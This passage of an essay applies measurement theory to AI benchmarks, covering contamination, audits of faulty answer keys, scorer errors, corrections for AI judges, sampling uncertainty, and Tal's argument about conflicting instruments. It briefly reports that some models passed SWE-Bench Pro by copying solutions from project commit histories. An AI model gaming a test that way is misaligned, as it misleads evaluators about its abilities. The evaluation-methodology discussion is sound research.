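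Borsboom describes the same situation with a lawn. The height of the grass can indicate the genetic quality of the seeds, because better seeds grow taller grass. If a gardener then mows half of the lawn, height also indicates which grass was mowed. Borsboom gives two ways to isolate the attribute of interest. A researcher can choose a population in which the other attributes don't vary, such as the unmown half. Or the researcher can block their effects, as personality testers try to do when they tell people that there are no right or wrong answers. Similarly, an evaluator of AI systems could compare models with the same training data, or give every model practice problems in the style of the test until further practice makes no difference.

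Contamination is harder to notice when *T* and *D* go together. If their correlation is ρ, the validity coefficient becomes

(*b* + ρ*c*) / √(*b*² + *c*² + 2ρ*bc* + σ²).

With ρ = 0.9, the contaminated test has a coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.45, although familiarity still affects the scores twice as much as reasoning does. The evaluator would discover this only by testing a system that reasons well but has seen few word problems, or one that reasons poorly but has seen many.

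### A high correlation with no response

In the extreme case, the construct doesn't affect the scores at all. If *b* is 0, *c* is 1, and there is no noise, the scores equal *D* plus the constant. Because *T* and *D* still correlate 0.9, the scores also correlate 0.9 with *T*.

Such a test could arise if its questions required only the recall of facts, and larger models both remembered more facts and reasoned better because they were larger. The coefficient of 0.9 is slightly higher than the 0.894 that the noisy test reaches with unlimited runs, so the coefficient alone would favour the test that ignores reasoning. The difference appears when reasoning changes and recall does not. One extra standard deviation of reasoning adds 10 points on the noisy test and nothing on the recall test. (If better reasoning itself improved recall, the scores would respond to reasoning indirectly.)

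A recall test would not measure reasoning even if its scores correlated perfectly with reasoning ability. Borsboom notes that the loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but a microphone that records the thunder doesn't measure the intensity of the lightning.

The correlation of 0.9 holds for one population of systems. A developer might train a small model to reason 1.5 standard deviations better than average while its recall stays one standard deviation below. Its expected score is 50%, 10 points below average. If developers produced enough such models for the correlation between reasoning and recall to fall to 0, the validity coefficient would also fall to 0, without any change to the test. Choosing systems with equal *D* makes the problem worse here, because they all get the same score although their reasoning still varies with a standard deviation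 of 0.44.

Model size may create this problem in real data. Psychologists use latent factor models to extract a few underlying abilities from many test scores. Kearns reports that when researchers apply these models to benchmark results, the extracted abilities are often proxies for model size. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, this model removed a dominant factor that appeared to represent size. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than an existing method based on how performance changes with size.

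These results come from one leaderboard, and they don't show that benchmarks measure only size. Being larger may make models reason better, in which case size affects the scores through *T* and isn't a contaminant. A factor that correlates with size is compatible with either explanation, but the two lead to different predictions for a small model that reasons unusually well.

### What each error leaves usable

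A measure with a known fault may still be good enough for some purposes. A user may want to rank systems, find out how far apart they are, check whether one passes a threshold, or track one system over time.

| Error | Ranking | Differences | Thresholds | Tracking change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Survives | Survive | Fail until someone subtracts the offset | Survives |
| Wrong scale factor | Survives | Wrong size, right proportions | Fail until someone rescales | Right direction, wrong size |
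| Saturation | Survives below the ceiling | Shrink near the ceiling | Survive below the ceiling | Stops at the ceiling |
| Noise | Survives with averaging | Survive with averaging | Survive with averaging, except very near the threshold | Survives with averaging |
| Contamination by *D* | Survives among systems with equal *D* | Survive among systems with equal *D* | Fail unless someone can correct for *D* | Survives while *D* stays constant |
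| Error that differs between groups | Survives within a group | Survive within a group | Fail in at least one group | Survives within a group while its error stays constant |

#### Offsets and scale factors

Medical laboratories distinguish a constant offset from a wrong scale factor by measuring a series of diluted samples and plotting the measured values against the expected ones. According to *Verification of quantitative analytical methods in medical laboratories*, the intercept of the fitted line gives the constant error and the slope gives the proportional error. If a bathroom scale reads 2, 22 and 62 kg with loads of 0, 20 and 60 kg, the intercept is 2 kg, and subtracting 2 kg from each reading corrects the error. If it reads 0, 22 and 66 kg with the same loads, the slope is 1.1, and dividing each reading by 1.1 corrects the error.

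Benchmarks can have a wrong scale factor too. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the problems, these problems are of average difficulty, and no model gives the key's wrong answers. A model that solves 60% of the problems then scores 57%, and one that solves 80% scores 76%. The ranking is still right, and the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 19, but a customer who requires 78% would reject the better model by mistake. Dividing both scores by 0.95 recovers the true scores.

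This kind of error multiplies the whole score, so it leaves the validity coefficient unchanged. An error that weakens only the score's response to the construct is much more serious. If *b* fell from 1 to 0.2 on the noisy test while *c* and σ stayed the same, the coefficient of a single run would drop from 0.67 to 0.18.

#### Saturation

A scale that stops at 150 kg can be used to check whether a man is light enough for a ladder rated for 100 kg, but not to detect that a patient has gone from 180 to 160 kg. In the measurement model, *b* is 1 up to the ceiling and 0 above it. A benchmark has a similar ceiling when the best models solve nearly everything on it. A multiple-choice test with four options also has a floor, because models that can solve none of the problems score about 25% by guessing.

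Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 book set out classical test theory, held that a score measures a construct if its expected value rises with the construct. By that criterion, the scale measures weight for people under 150 kg but not for heavier people.

#### Noise

Random error does most of its damage to judgements about individuals. The *Validity* chapter separates accuracy for a person from accuracy for a group, and accepts that a noisy measure may be valid for the group. The jittery bathroom scale, whose readings have a standard deviation of 1.2 kg, could easily put a wrestler in the wrong weight class. Averaged over 400 wrestlers, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.06 kg. (The same chapter says that a measure cannot be valid and unreliable, which is hard to square with this distinction.)

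Random measurement error usually makes real relationships look weaker and rarely creates false ones. In studies of environmental and occupational health, errors in measured exposure bias the estimated risk towards zero on average if they are unrelated to the outcome, according to *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*. One exception is when people report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire, because the errors in the two answers may be related. The same problem could arise when an AI judge scores each answer for both honesty and clarity. If an irrelevant feature of the answers raises both scores, honesty and clarity will seem more closely related than they are.

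#### Contamination

The body-fat app from the first section fails at ranking people because muscle affects its score. But if a man loses 3 kg of fat while his muscle, bone and water stay the same, his score falls by exactly the right amount. A test contaminated by familiarity can also track one model's reasoning over time if the model's familiarity with the problems stays constant. Developers can't assume it does, since extra training on word problems may increase familiarity as well as improve reasoning.

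#### Error that differs between groups

Borsboom imagines a psychologist who has no ruler and measures height by questionnaire. One item is "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet thinks of a women's team and says yes, while a man of the same height thinks of a men's team and says no. The item is useful for ranking people of the same sex by height, but anyone who pools the answers will overestimate women's height relative to men's. Borsboom points out that the item is unbiased as a measure of height relative to one's own sex, so discarding it would waste information. Human raters who know that a model is small may do something similar if they judge its answers against those of other small models.

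The amount of random error can also differ between groups. *Effects of Recall and Selection Biases on Modeling Cancer Risk* simulates studies that ask people with cancer (cases) and people without it (controls) how much they used mobile phones. In one scenario, the cases' reports had 10% more random error than the controls', though neither group tended to report too much or too little. The extra error spread out the cases' reports, so cases were overrepresented at both ends of the scale. As a result, the estimated risk was U-shaped, with both light and heavy phone use looking dangerous, and the rate of false positives in the lowest and highest tenths of use rose to around 28%.

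A leaderboard can mislead in the same way. Suppose two families of models have the same average reasoning ability, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, but the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one family and 1.5 in the other. About 4% of the first family and 13% of the second will score more than 2 units above average. Someone who looks only at the top of the table would think the second family produces more excellent reasoners.

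If experts can check some of the scores, an analyst can estimate the error in each group. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain that a validation sample allows sound conclusions even when an AI system's labels are arbitrarily biased, because the analyst learns the errors from the sample without assuming anything about how the system produces them. For example, an AI judge might label 62% of a model's 10,000 answers honest. In a random sample of 400 answers, the judge labels 60% honest and experts label 53% honest. The judge overstates the share by about 7 points, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 is about 55%. Repeating this for every model makes their averages comparable if the experts' labels are right, but it doesn't reveal which individual labels are wrong.

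Even when the noise has the same variance in every group, equal scores can lead to different best estimates of *T*. Suppose *X* = *T* + *e* in two groups with the same average. The noise variance is 1 in both groups, but the variance of *T* is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. For a system that scores 2 units above average, the best estimate of *T* is 1 unit above average in the first group and 1.6 in the second, because *T* accounts for a larger share of the variation in the second group's scores. Borsboom discusses a similar problem in people, where the best predictions of doctors' performance would need a cut-off of 115 on an intelligence test for one ethnic group and 120 for another. Most people would find the different cut-offs unfair, even though the test is unbiased.

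### When inaccuracy becomes invalidity

The size of an error doesn't decide whether a measure is invalid. An offset of 20 kg leaves every ranking intact, while a small effect of familiarity can reverse the order of two models that are nearly equal in reasoning. An inaccurate measure becomes invalid for a particular use when at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The scores don't respond to the construct in the systems being measured.
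2. Irrelevant causes decide the comparison of interest.
3. The error differs between the things compared, and nobody has removed the difference.
4. The link between scores and construct fails in the conditions of use.

The causal definition of validity, from Borsboom and colleagues, and the interpretive definition, from Messick and the *Standards*, give different verdicts on them.

| Condition | Causal definition | Interpretive definition |
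|---|---|---|
| No response to the construct | Invalid | Invalid as a measure, but may support predictions |
| Irrelevant causes decide the comparison | Valid if the construct still affects scores | Invalid for that comparison |
| Error differs between the things compared | Valid if the construct still affects scores | Invalid for comparing them |
| The link fails in the conditions of use | Invalid if the construct has stopped affecting scores | Invalid for that use |

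A Monty Python sketch retold in the *Validity* chapter illustrates a score that doesn't respond to the construct. Researchers give penguins an intelligence test in English, and the penguins get an IQ of 2. For a fair comparison, the researchers then test humans who speak no English. The humans do no better, so the researchers conclude that penguins are cleverer than people because penguins do equally well with smaller brains. Intelligence has no effect on the scores of test-takers who can't read the questions, so the test is invalid for them by either definition. The recall test is also invalid by the causal definition, despite its correlation of 0.9. By the interpretive definition, the claim that it measures reasoning fails, but the claim that higher-scoring models in the present population probably reason better is well supported.

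Whether irrelevant causes decide a comparison depends on the systems being compared. On the invented test with *c* = 0.5, each standard deviation of familiarity adds 5 points to a score. If an evaluator knows that two models differ by at most one standard deviation in familiarity and has averaged away the noise, at least 7 points of a 12-point gap must be due to reasoning. A 4-point gap could be entirely due to familiarity. Messick could therefore accept the first comparison and reject the second. Borsboom would call the test valid in both because reasoning affects the scores, and would say the contamination affects how well the test measures reasoning. The stricter condition from *Validity and Truth* would rule the test out because familiarity also affects the scores.

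Borsboom treats differences in error between groups in the same way. A test can be biased as a measure of intelligence only if it measures intelligence, so bias presupposes validity. Borsboom also doubts that validity can come in degrees. Suppose intelligence accounts for more of the variance in one IQ test than in another, but the first test is biased against women and the second is noisier but unbiased. Borsboom sees no way to decide which test is more valid overall. This is a good objection to a single overall score for validity, but a user with a definite purpose can still choose. The biased test is better for ranking women against one another, and the noisy one is better for comparing women's average with men's.

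A link can fail in two ways under the conditions of use. The construct may stop affecting the scores, as it does above the ceiling of a saturated test, and Borsboom allows that an attribute may affect scores in some populations and not in others. Or a correlation that the user relied on may stop holding, as with the small model that has good reasoning and poor recall. By the causal definition, the recall test was invalid even while the correlation held. By the interpretive definition, losing the correlation removes the support for a prediction that used to be reasonable. Training a model directly on a benchmark's tasks can cause either failure. Dell and Rambachan note that when analysts have no random validation sample from the setting they care about, the credibility of their conclusions depends on assumptions about how AI models behave across settings.

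Taken literally, the interpretive definition covers more than these four conditions. If the offset scale shows 71 kg, the claim that the boxer weighs over 70 kg lacks good support and would count as invalid. Calling the reading inaccurate is more useful, because calling the scale invalid would suggest that the boxer needs a different kind of instrument.

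## Checking that the procedure carries out its own definition

Someone who doubts a benchmark score should check for ordinary errors before asking whether the benchmark measures the wrong property, because a faulty answer key can make a model seem to lack an ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine questions that the model kept getting wrong. The model scored 78.7% on the questions that remained after this audit.

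Ordinary errors are also easier to agree on than definitions. Two physicists who disagree about what physical reasoning is can still agree that an answer in the key has the wrong sign. If two reasoning benchmarks rank the same models differently, an evaluator can't conclude that they measure different abilities until she has ruled out errors in both answer keys.

Dell and Rambachan distinguish observational validity, which is whether a procedure carries out its stated definition, from construct validity, which is whether that definition captures the concept its users care about. "Definition" here means a working rule that an expert could apply to each case, such as "an answer to a word problem is right if its final number solves the problem". Software that mishandles the comma in "1,200" misapplies this rule, which is a failure of observational validity. GSM8K's lack of geometry problems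 limits its construct validity as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

An evaluator can check observational validity by first auditing the items and their answer keys, then testing the scorer, and then estimating sampling uncertainty. The order matters because testing the scorer requires a correct key, and if answers are scored wrongly, the error bar will be around the wrong number.

### Items and answer keys

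SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro take tasks from the history of real software projects and run tests on the code a model writes. OpenAI audited both in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The research organisation Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (June 2026). Zhou, Colaco and colleagues audited BIRD, in which a model turns an English question into an SQL database query, in *SALUS* (2026).

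| Benchmark | Items checked | Selection | Checkers | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | At least six software engineers per problem, plus a second team for every flag | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | AI agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task | 200 by the agents' review, 249 by the engineers' |
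| FrontierMath | The whole benchmark, then 350 problems | None | An AI-assisted review, then people | 42% |
| BIRD (development set) | 200 | Random | Zhou and colleagues | 34% |

BIRD's auditors drew a random sample, so readers can apply their 34% to the whole development set, give or take about 7 points. OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely than others to be faulty. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified if the 362 problems it didn't audit are all sound. Even 16.4% would matter, because a model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%.

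Many of these tests reject working code. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforce a detail that the problem description doesn't require. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

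SWE-Bench Pro also has the opposite problem, tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the model with the highest pass rate at the time, 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed some because their tests were weak and others because it had seen the fixes in training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

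The 30% figure may be too low because the deeper reviews skipped the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person's audit of the full set, reports that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, a narrower category that leaves out tests that are too lenient. For BIRD, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier audits with error rates from about 7% to over 50%, and attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error. An audit is itself a measurement, so auditors have to define what they are counting, such as whether an ambiguous question is an error.

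Earlier expert checks had missed many of these faults. SWE-bench Verified came from a clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. The BIRD team released a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI ordered second reviews of a random subsample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Later, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, in a note on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The subsample was random, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the increase. The earlier reviewers may have missed errors, which is easy to do when a typical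 problem takes a specialist several hours, or they may have counted fewer things as errors.

Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. The errors therefore had little effect on judgments of which model was best at mathematics, but they misled anyone who used the gap between a score and 100% to judge how much models still had to improve.

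#### Audits that look only at failures

An audit can also overstate a model's accuracy. On HLE-Physics and three other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues sent the physicists only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On the three that draw on published exercises, the physicists attributed the failure to the model in only 4 of 152 cases. But a wrong answer that matched a wrong key would have been scored as correct, so the physicists would never have seen the question.

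The HLE-Physics score rose because the audit removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model got about 95 of 202 right on an average attempt before the audit and about 91 of 116 afterwards, so the new score is only as trustworthy as the decision to remove those questions. OpenAI likewise has an interest in the verdicts on coding benchmarks that score its models, and it funded FrontierMath. An auditor can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of items, including ones the models passed, and by judging each item before seeing how a model answered it. OpenAI's engineers did something close to this on SWE-Bench Pro, forming a view from the task, its tests and its reference solution before reading the AI analysis.

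#### Audits by AI models

Zhou and colleagues also built an automatic auditor. Four language models each write a query for the same question, and if their results agree with each other but not with the key, the key is suspect. If each model is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. However, Dell and Rambachan report that leading models tend to make mistakes on the same items, and that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose models from different families, added other signals and gave more weight to models that seemed reliable on a given kind of query. On 298 tasks that people had checked, the system reached an F1 score of 92%, against 89% for a simple majority vote, which is good enough to help a human auditor decide where to look first.

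### The scorer

A scorer can reject right answers even when the key is correct. One problem in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, is to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The key has √6*P*/18, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The two are equal, but the scorer compares how expressions are written, so it gave GPT-5.6-Sol's answer a score of zero.

An evaluator can catch such faults by giving the scorer answers whose proper scores she knows. These should include right answers in unusual forms, wrong answers that resemble the answer key, and an empty submission. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave a booking alone, because a scorer that checks only the booking gives a correct refusal and inactivity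 the same score.

Scoring errors can be large. GPT-5.6-Sol's reported score on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, was 32.3% on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues regraded it on 56 of them with the original wording and got 82.6%. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. But they didn't have the official answers and used solutions their own physicists had derived, so some of the gap could come from differences between their solutions and the official ones.

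### AI judges

Evaluators often ask a language model to judge essays and explanations, because software can't match these against an answer key. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 are dishonest, and flags the ones it classifies as dishonest. It flags 90% of the dishonest answers (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 80% of the honest ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 90 dishonest answers and 180 of the 900 honest ones, so the observed rate of dishonesty is 27%, though the true rate is 10%.

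In general, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here it gives (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70, or 10%, which is correct.

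To find the sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator compares the judge with reference labels, usually from people. Suppose these people had marked impolite answers as dishonest and polite ones as honest. Then 0.90 is the share of impolite answers that the judge flags, and 0.80 is the share of polite answers that it does not flag. The equation still gives 10%, but this is now the exact rate of impoliteness. The rate of dishonesty could be 2% or 40%, and more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of impoliteness more precise.

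#### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and the correction magnifies the errors in those estimates. If the evaluator has labels for 100 dishonest and 100 honest answers, the corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 21%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as known would give a standard error of only 2 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends intervals that reflect uncertainty from both the judged answers and the labelled ones. In this example, nearly all the added uncertainty comes from the specificity, because it applies to the honest answers, which are the majority. Labelling 1,000 honest answers instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 2.6 points.

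*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses a further risk in comparing two models, which is that the judge's accuracy can differ between them. Suppose a second model is also dishonest 10% of the time, but its blunt style causes more false alarms, so the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.75 and the judge flags 31.5% of them. An evaluator who reuses the first model's specificity of 0.80 gets a corrected rate of 16% and concludes that the second model lies more. If the judge were poor, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 for the first model, the same 5-point mismatch would produce a corrected rate of 32.5%. Labelling a separate sample for each model avoids the problem.

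#### What judges and their references record

People who supply reference labels don't always agree on what the labels mean. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Of three later papers that tested AI judges on fluency, one kept the original definition but described the lowest rating as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another used its own definition and a scale from 1 to 3, and the third gave no definition. A correlation between an AI judge's ratings and human ratings is hard to interpret when the judge and the humans had different instructions.

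Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. A judge that treats polite answers as honest would make the same kind of mistake. Comparing its labels with good reference labels for honesty would reveal this, because its errors would be concentrated among polite lies and blunt truths.

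Agreement between raters can't replace that comparison. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion is weak evidence about the whole field. He also points out that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input. If five judges all mistake politeness for honesty, their ratings will agree closely but won't measure honesty.

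Small changes to a judge's instructions can also change the conclusions. Dell and Rambachan describe a replication of labelling tasks from 21 published studies. In it, a few rephrased prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. An evaluator who tries several prompts should choose between them by comparing their errors on labelled answers, before seeing which model scores best under each prompt.

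Language-model judges can still be useful, and a fixed rule can be worse. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers, scorer errors accounted for most of the failures that Ansari and colleagues' physicists examined. On UGPhysics, which adds a language model as a judge, they accounted for 3 of 22. The comparison isn't clean because the benchmarks contain different questions, but a language model can recognise two forms of the same expression more easily than a rule that compares their symbols. Even weak judges can help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that calibrating a full panel of judges on labelled data usually gives better estimates than dropping the less accurate ones, because calibration can estimate and remove a consistent bias.

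### What a random validation sample can repair

An evaluator can correct a judge's average with accurate expert labels from a random sample, as in the earlier example of a judge that overstated honesty by 7 points. A bad judge then makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The loss of precision can be large. In the example with a true rate of 10%, the judge's labels have a correlation of only 0.47 with the truth. If experts label 200 random answers and the judge labels a million more, a formula from Dell and Rambachan shows that the combined sample is about as precise as 260 expert labels alone. For a rare property, an evaluator may gain more from another hundred expert labels than from a million labels from the judge. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a yes-or-no question when the AI labels are reasonably accurate.

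The correction depends on how the evaluator selects the sample. Someone looking for rare lies might ask experts to check only answers with words such as "guarantee". The judge may make different errors on the other answers, which this sample can't measure. The evaluator can check some kinds of answer more often, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection. For example, an evaluator could send experts 20% of the answers on which two judges disagree and 2% of the rest, then count each label from the first group 5 times and each label from the second 50 times. OpenAI didn't select its 138 coding problems this way, so its audit can show that SWE-bench Verified is faulty but can't supply a corrected score for all 500 problems.

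A random sample can't correct errors in the reference labels. Dell and Rambachan note that data with arbitrary errors can't correct other data with arbitrary errors, and they advise researchers to keep the sample small and supervise it closely. A random sample also can't fix a bad definition. If the written rule for honesty rewards politeness, careful experts will follow it and the judge's corrected rate will match theirs, so observational validity will be excellent even though the definition is wrong.

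### Sampling uncertainty

A benchmark's items are usually a small sample of the problems that its users care about. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independently chosen items, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 90% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of 0.8 points, so its 95% interval extends about 1.6 points either way. Scores on small benchmarks are much less precise. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June 2026, but that tier has 41 private problems, so the interval extends about 10 points either way.

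Running the model again doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. A model that gives the same answers every time will get 88% on every run, but it might get 80% or 95% on another 41 problems of the same kind. Someone who just wants to know how the model does on these 41 needs to consider only the variation between runs.

Comparing two models item by item gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose that model A solves 1,187 of the GSM8K problems and model B solves 1,161, a difference of 2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as coming from separate samples gives an interval from −0.4 to 4.4 points, which includes zero. But both models answered the same problems. If A alone solved 50 of them and B alone solved 24, the interval narrows to 0.7 to 3.2 points, and the evaluator can be fairly confident that A is better at problems like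 these.

These intervals assume that the scores are right. On BIRD, the leading systems are 1 to 3 points apart. Zhou and colleagues estimate, using an automatic auditor, that about 37% of the answer keys are wrong. They calculate that with this many errors, a gap of up to 5.09 points can't reliably separate two systems, so the scores can't distinguish the top system from the next 20.

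## Deciding whether conflicting results show error or different quantities

Two scores can still be far apart after someone corrects the answer key, tests the scorer and calculates the error bars. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were from the same day, and only the harness differed. Either one score is inaccurate, or both are accurate measurements of different quantities.

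The philosopher Eran Tal studied conflicting results from physical instruments in his thesis, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012). In a 2019 article, he argued that evidence alone cannot settle whether such a conflict is due to error or to the instruments measuring different quantities.

### Tal's argument

A mercury thermometer and a sealed alcohol thermometer both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. Their maker divided the space between those marks into 100 equal steps on each. In a warm bath, the mercury thermometer reads 50 and the alcohol thermometer reads about 44. Tal's argument applies to this case roughly as follows.

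1. If two procedures disagree by more than their stated uncertainties, either at least one result is inaccurate or the procedures measure different quantities. The alcohol thermometer may be 6 degrees out, or one instrument may measure how mercury expands and the other how alcohol expands.
2. Nobody can look up the true value. To find an instrument's error, people have to compare it with another instrument or calculate the error from a model of how it works.
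3. Both methods assume a common quantity. "The alcohol reads 6 degrees too low" makes sense only if the alcohol thermometer measures temperature in the first place.
4. An undetected systematic error could explain any disagreement between instruments that measure the same quantity. It could also make instruments that measure different quantities seem to agree.
5. A third instrument raises the same question. If an air thermometer also reads 50, air and mercury may both be right or may share an error, and the comparison assumes that the air thermometer measures temperature too.

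Tal concludes that the readings alone can't show whether they conflict because of error or because they measure different quantities. He thinks nobody can separately test the assumption that they measure the same quantity, because the test "would require yet another calibration, leading to an infinite regress" (quoted in Jalloh, 2024, *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*).

The argument shows that someone can always blame a hidden error, but not that such an error is always plausible. Tal's answer relies on this difference. Two procedures measure one quantity if scientists can model both as measuring it, correct each for its known systematic errors, and find that the corrected results agree within the uncertainties that the models imply. Tal holds that scientists can't justify any of these conditions without the other two, so they have to assess them together. Their verdict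 is also relative to the models and the background theory, and a better theory could overturn it.

A common test of agreement is whether

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| ≤ 2√(*u*₁² + *u*₂²),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the corrected results and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their standard uncertainties. If each thermometer has an uncertainty of 0.5 degrees, the limit is 1.4 degrees, so readings of 50 and 44 conflict. If each has an uncertainty of 5 degrees, the limit is 14 degrees and the readings agree. But this agreement is worth little, because readings of 50 and 37 would have passed too.

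### Thermometers with different fluids

The first conflict in the history of thermometry was between instruments and people's skin. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) points out that early fluid-filled instruments showed that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel warmer in winter. People came to trust the instruments, partly because their readings varied less between observers. It is more informative to say that skin also responds to something else, such as the contrast with the air outside the cave, than to say that it measures temperature badly.

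Thermometers marked in the same way but filled with different fluids can give different readings at the same temperature. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water about 26. Water is easy to reject because it contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, so one height can correspond to two temperatures, and the height alone is not enough to correct the reading. Mercury and alcohol both keep rising as they warm, so a conversion table could turn either reading into the other, but it would not show which fluid rises by equal steps for equal increases in temperature.

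In 1896 the physicist Ernst Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal increases in temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard fluid. Tal replies in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013) that such accounts neglect the experiments behind the choice. Scientists settled on air in the mid-nineteenth century after comparing how well thermometers with different fluids reproduced their results.

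The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers in the 1840s by comparing ones that used the same fluid but differed in construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. If a bath has only one temperature, two mercury thermometers that give different readings in it can't both be right, and Regnault could conclude this without knowing the temperature. But air thermometers could have agreed even if air expanded unevenly, because they would all have had the same error.

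Thermodynamics later made it possible to check for that fault. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through heat and work, without reference to any particular fluid. He and James Joule then forced gases through a porous plug and used the measured cooling to estimate how far an air thermometer departs from Thomson's scale. Their correction came from a separate experiment, so they had not simply chosen it to make thermometers agree. By this standard, the alcohol thermometer with evenly spaced marks measures temperature inaccurately, and its maker can fix it by spacing the marks unevenly.

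### Caesium clocks and thermal radiation

The second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom. The definition adopted in 1967 didn't mention temperature. But the walls around the atoms emit thermal (blackbody) radiation, whose electric field slightly changes the frequency of the transition. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) puts the change at about 2 parts in 10¹⁴ at 40 °C in *Measurements of the duration of the TAI scale interval*, a table comparing national clocks with International Atomic Time. An error of that size amounts to one second in about 1.6 million years.

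The shift grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, and at 20 °C it is about 1.5 parts in 10¹⁴. Two otherwise perfect clocks, one at 20 °C and one at 40 °C, would therefore disagree by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. Under the original wording, both clocks counted the right number of caesium periods, so someone could have said that neither was wrong and that one measured time in "20-degree seconds" and the other in "40-degree seconds".

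Physicists treated the difference as an error because they could explain it. In the early 1980s they calculated from the theory of atoms in electric fields that thermal radiation should shift the frequency. BIPM's table for 1993 to 1998 still marked which clocks' results were corrected for this shift. In 1996 the committee responsible for the second recommended the correction for all primary clocks, and in 1997 a note specified that the definition refers to a caesium atom at 0 K. The note established which quantity the clocks should realise, and the theory gave the size of the correction.

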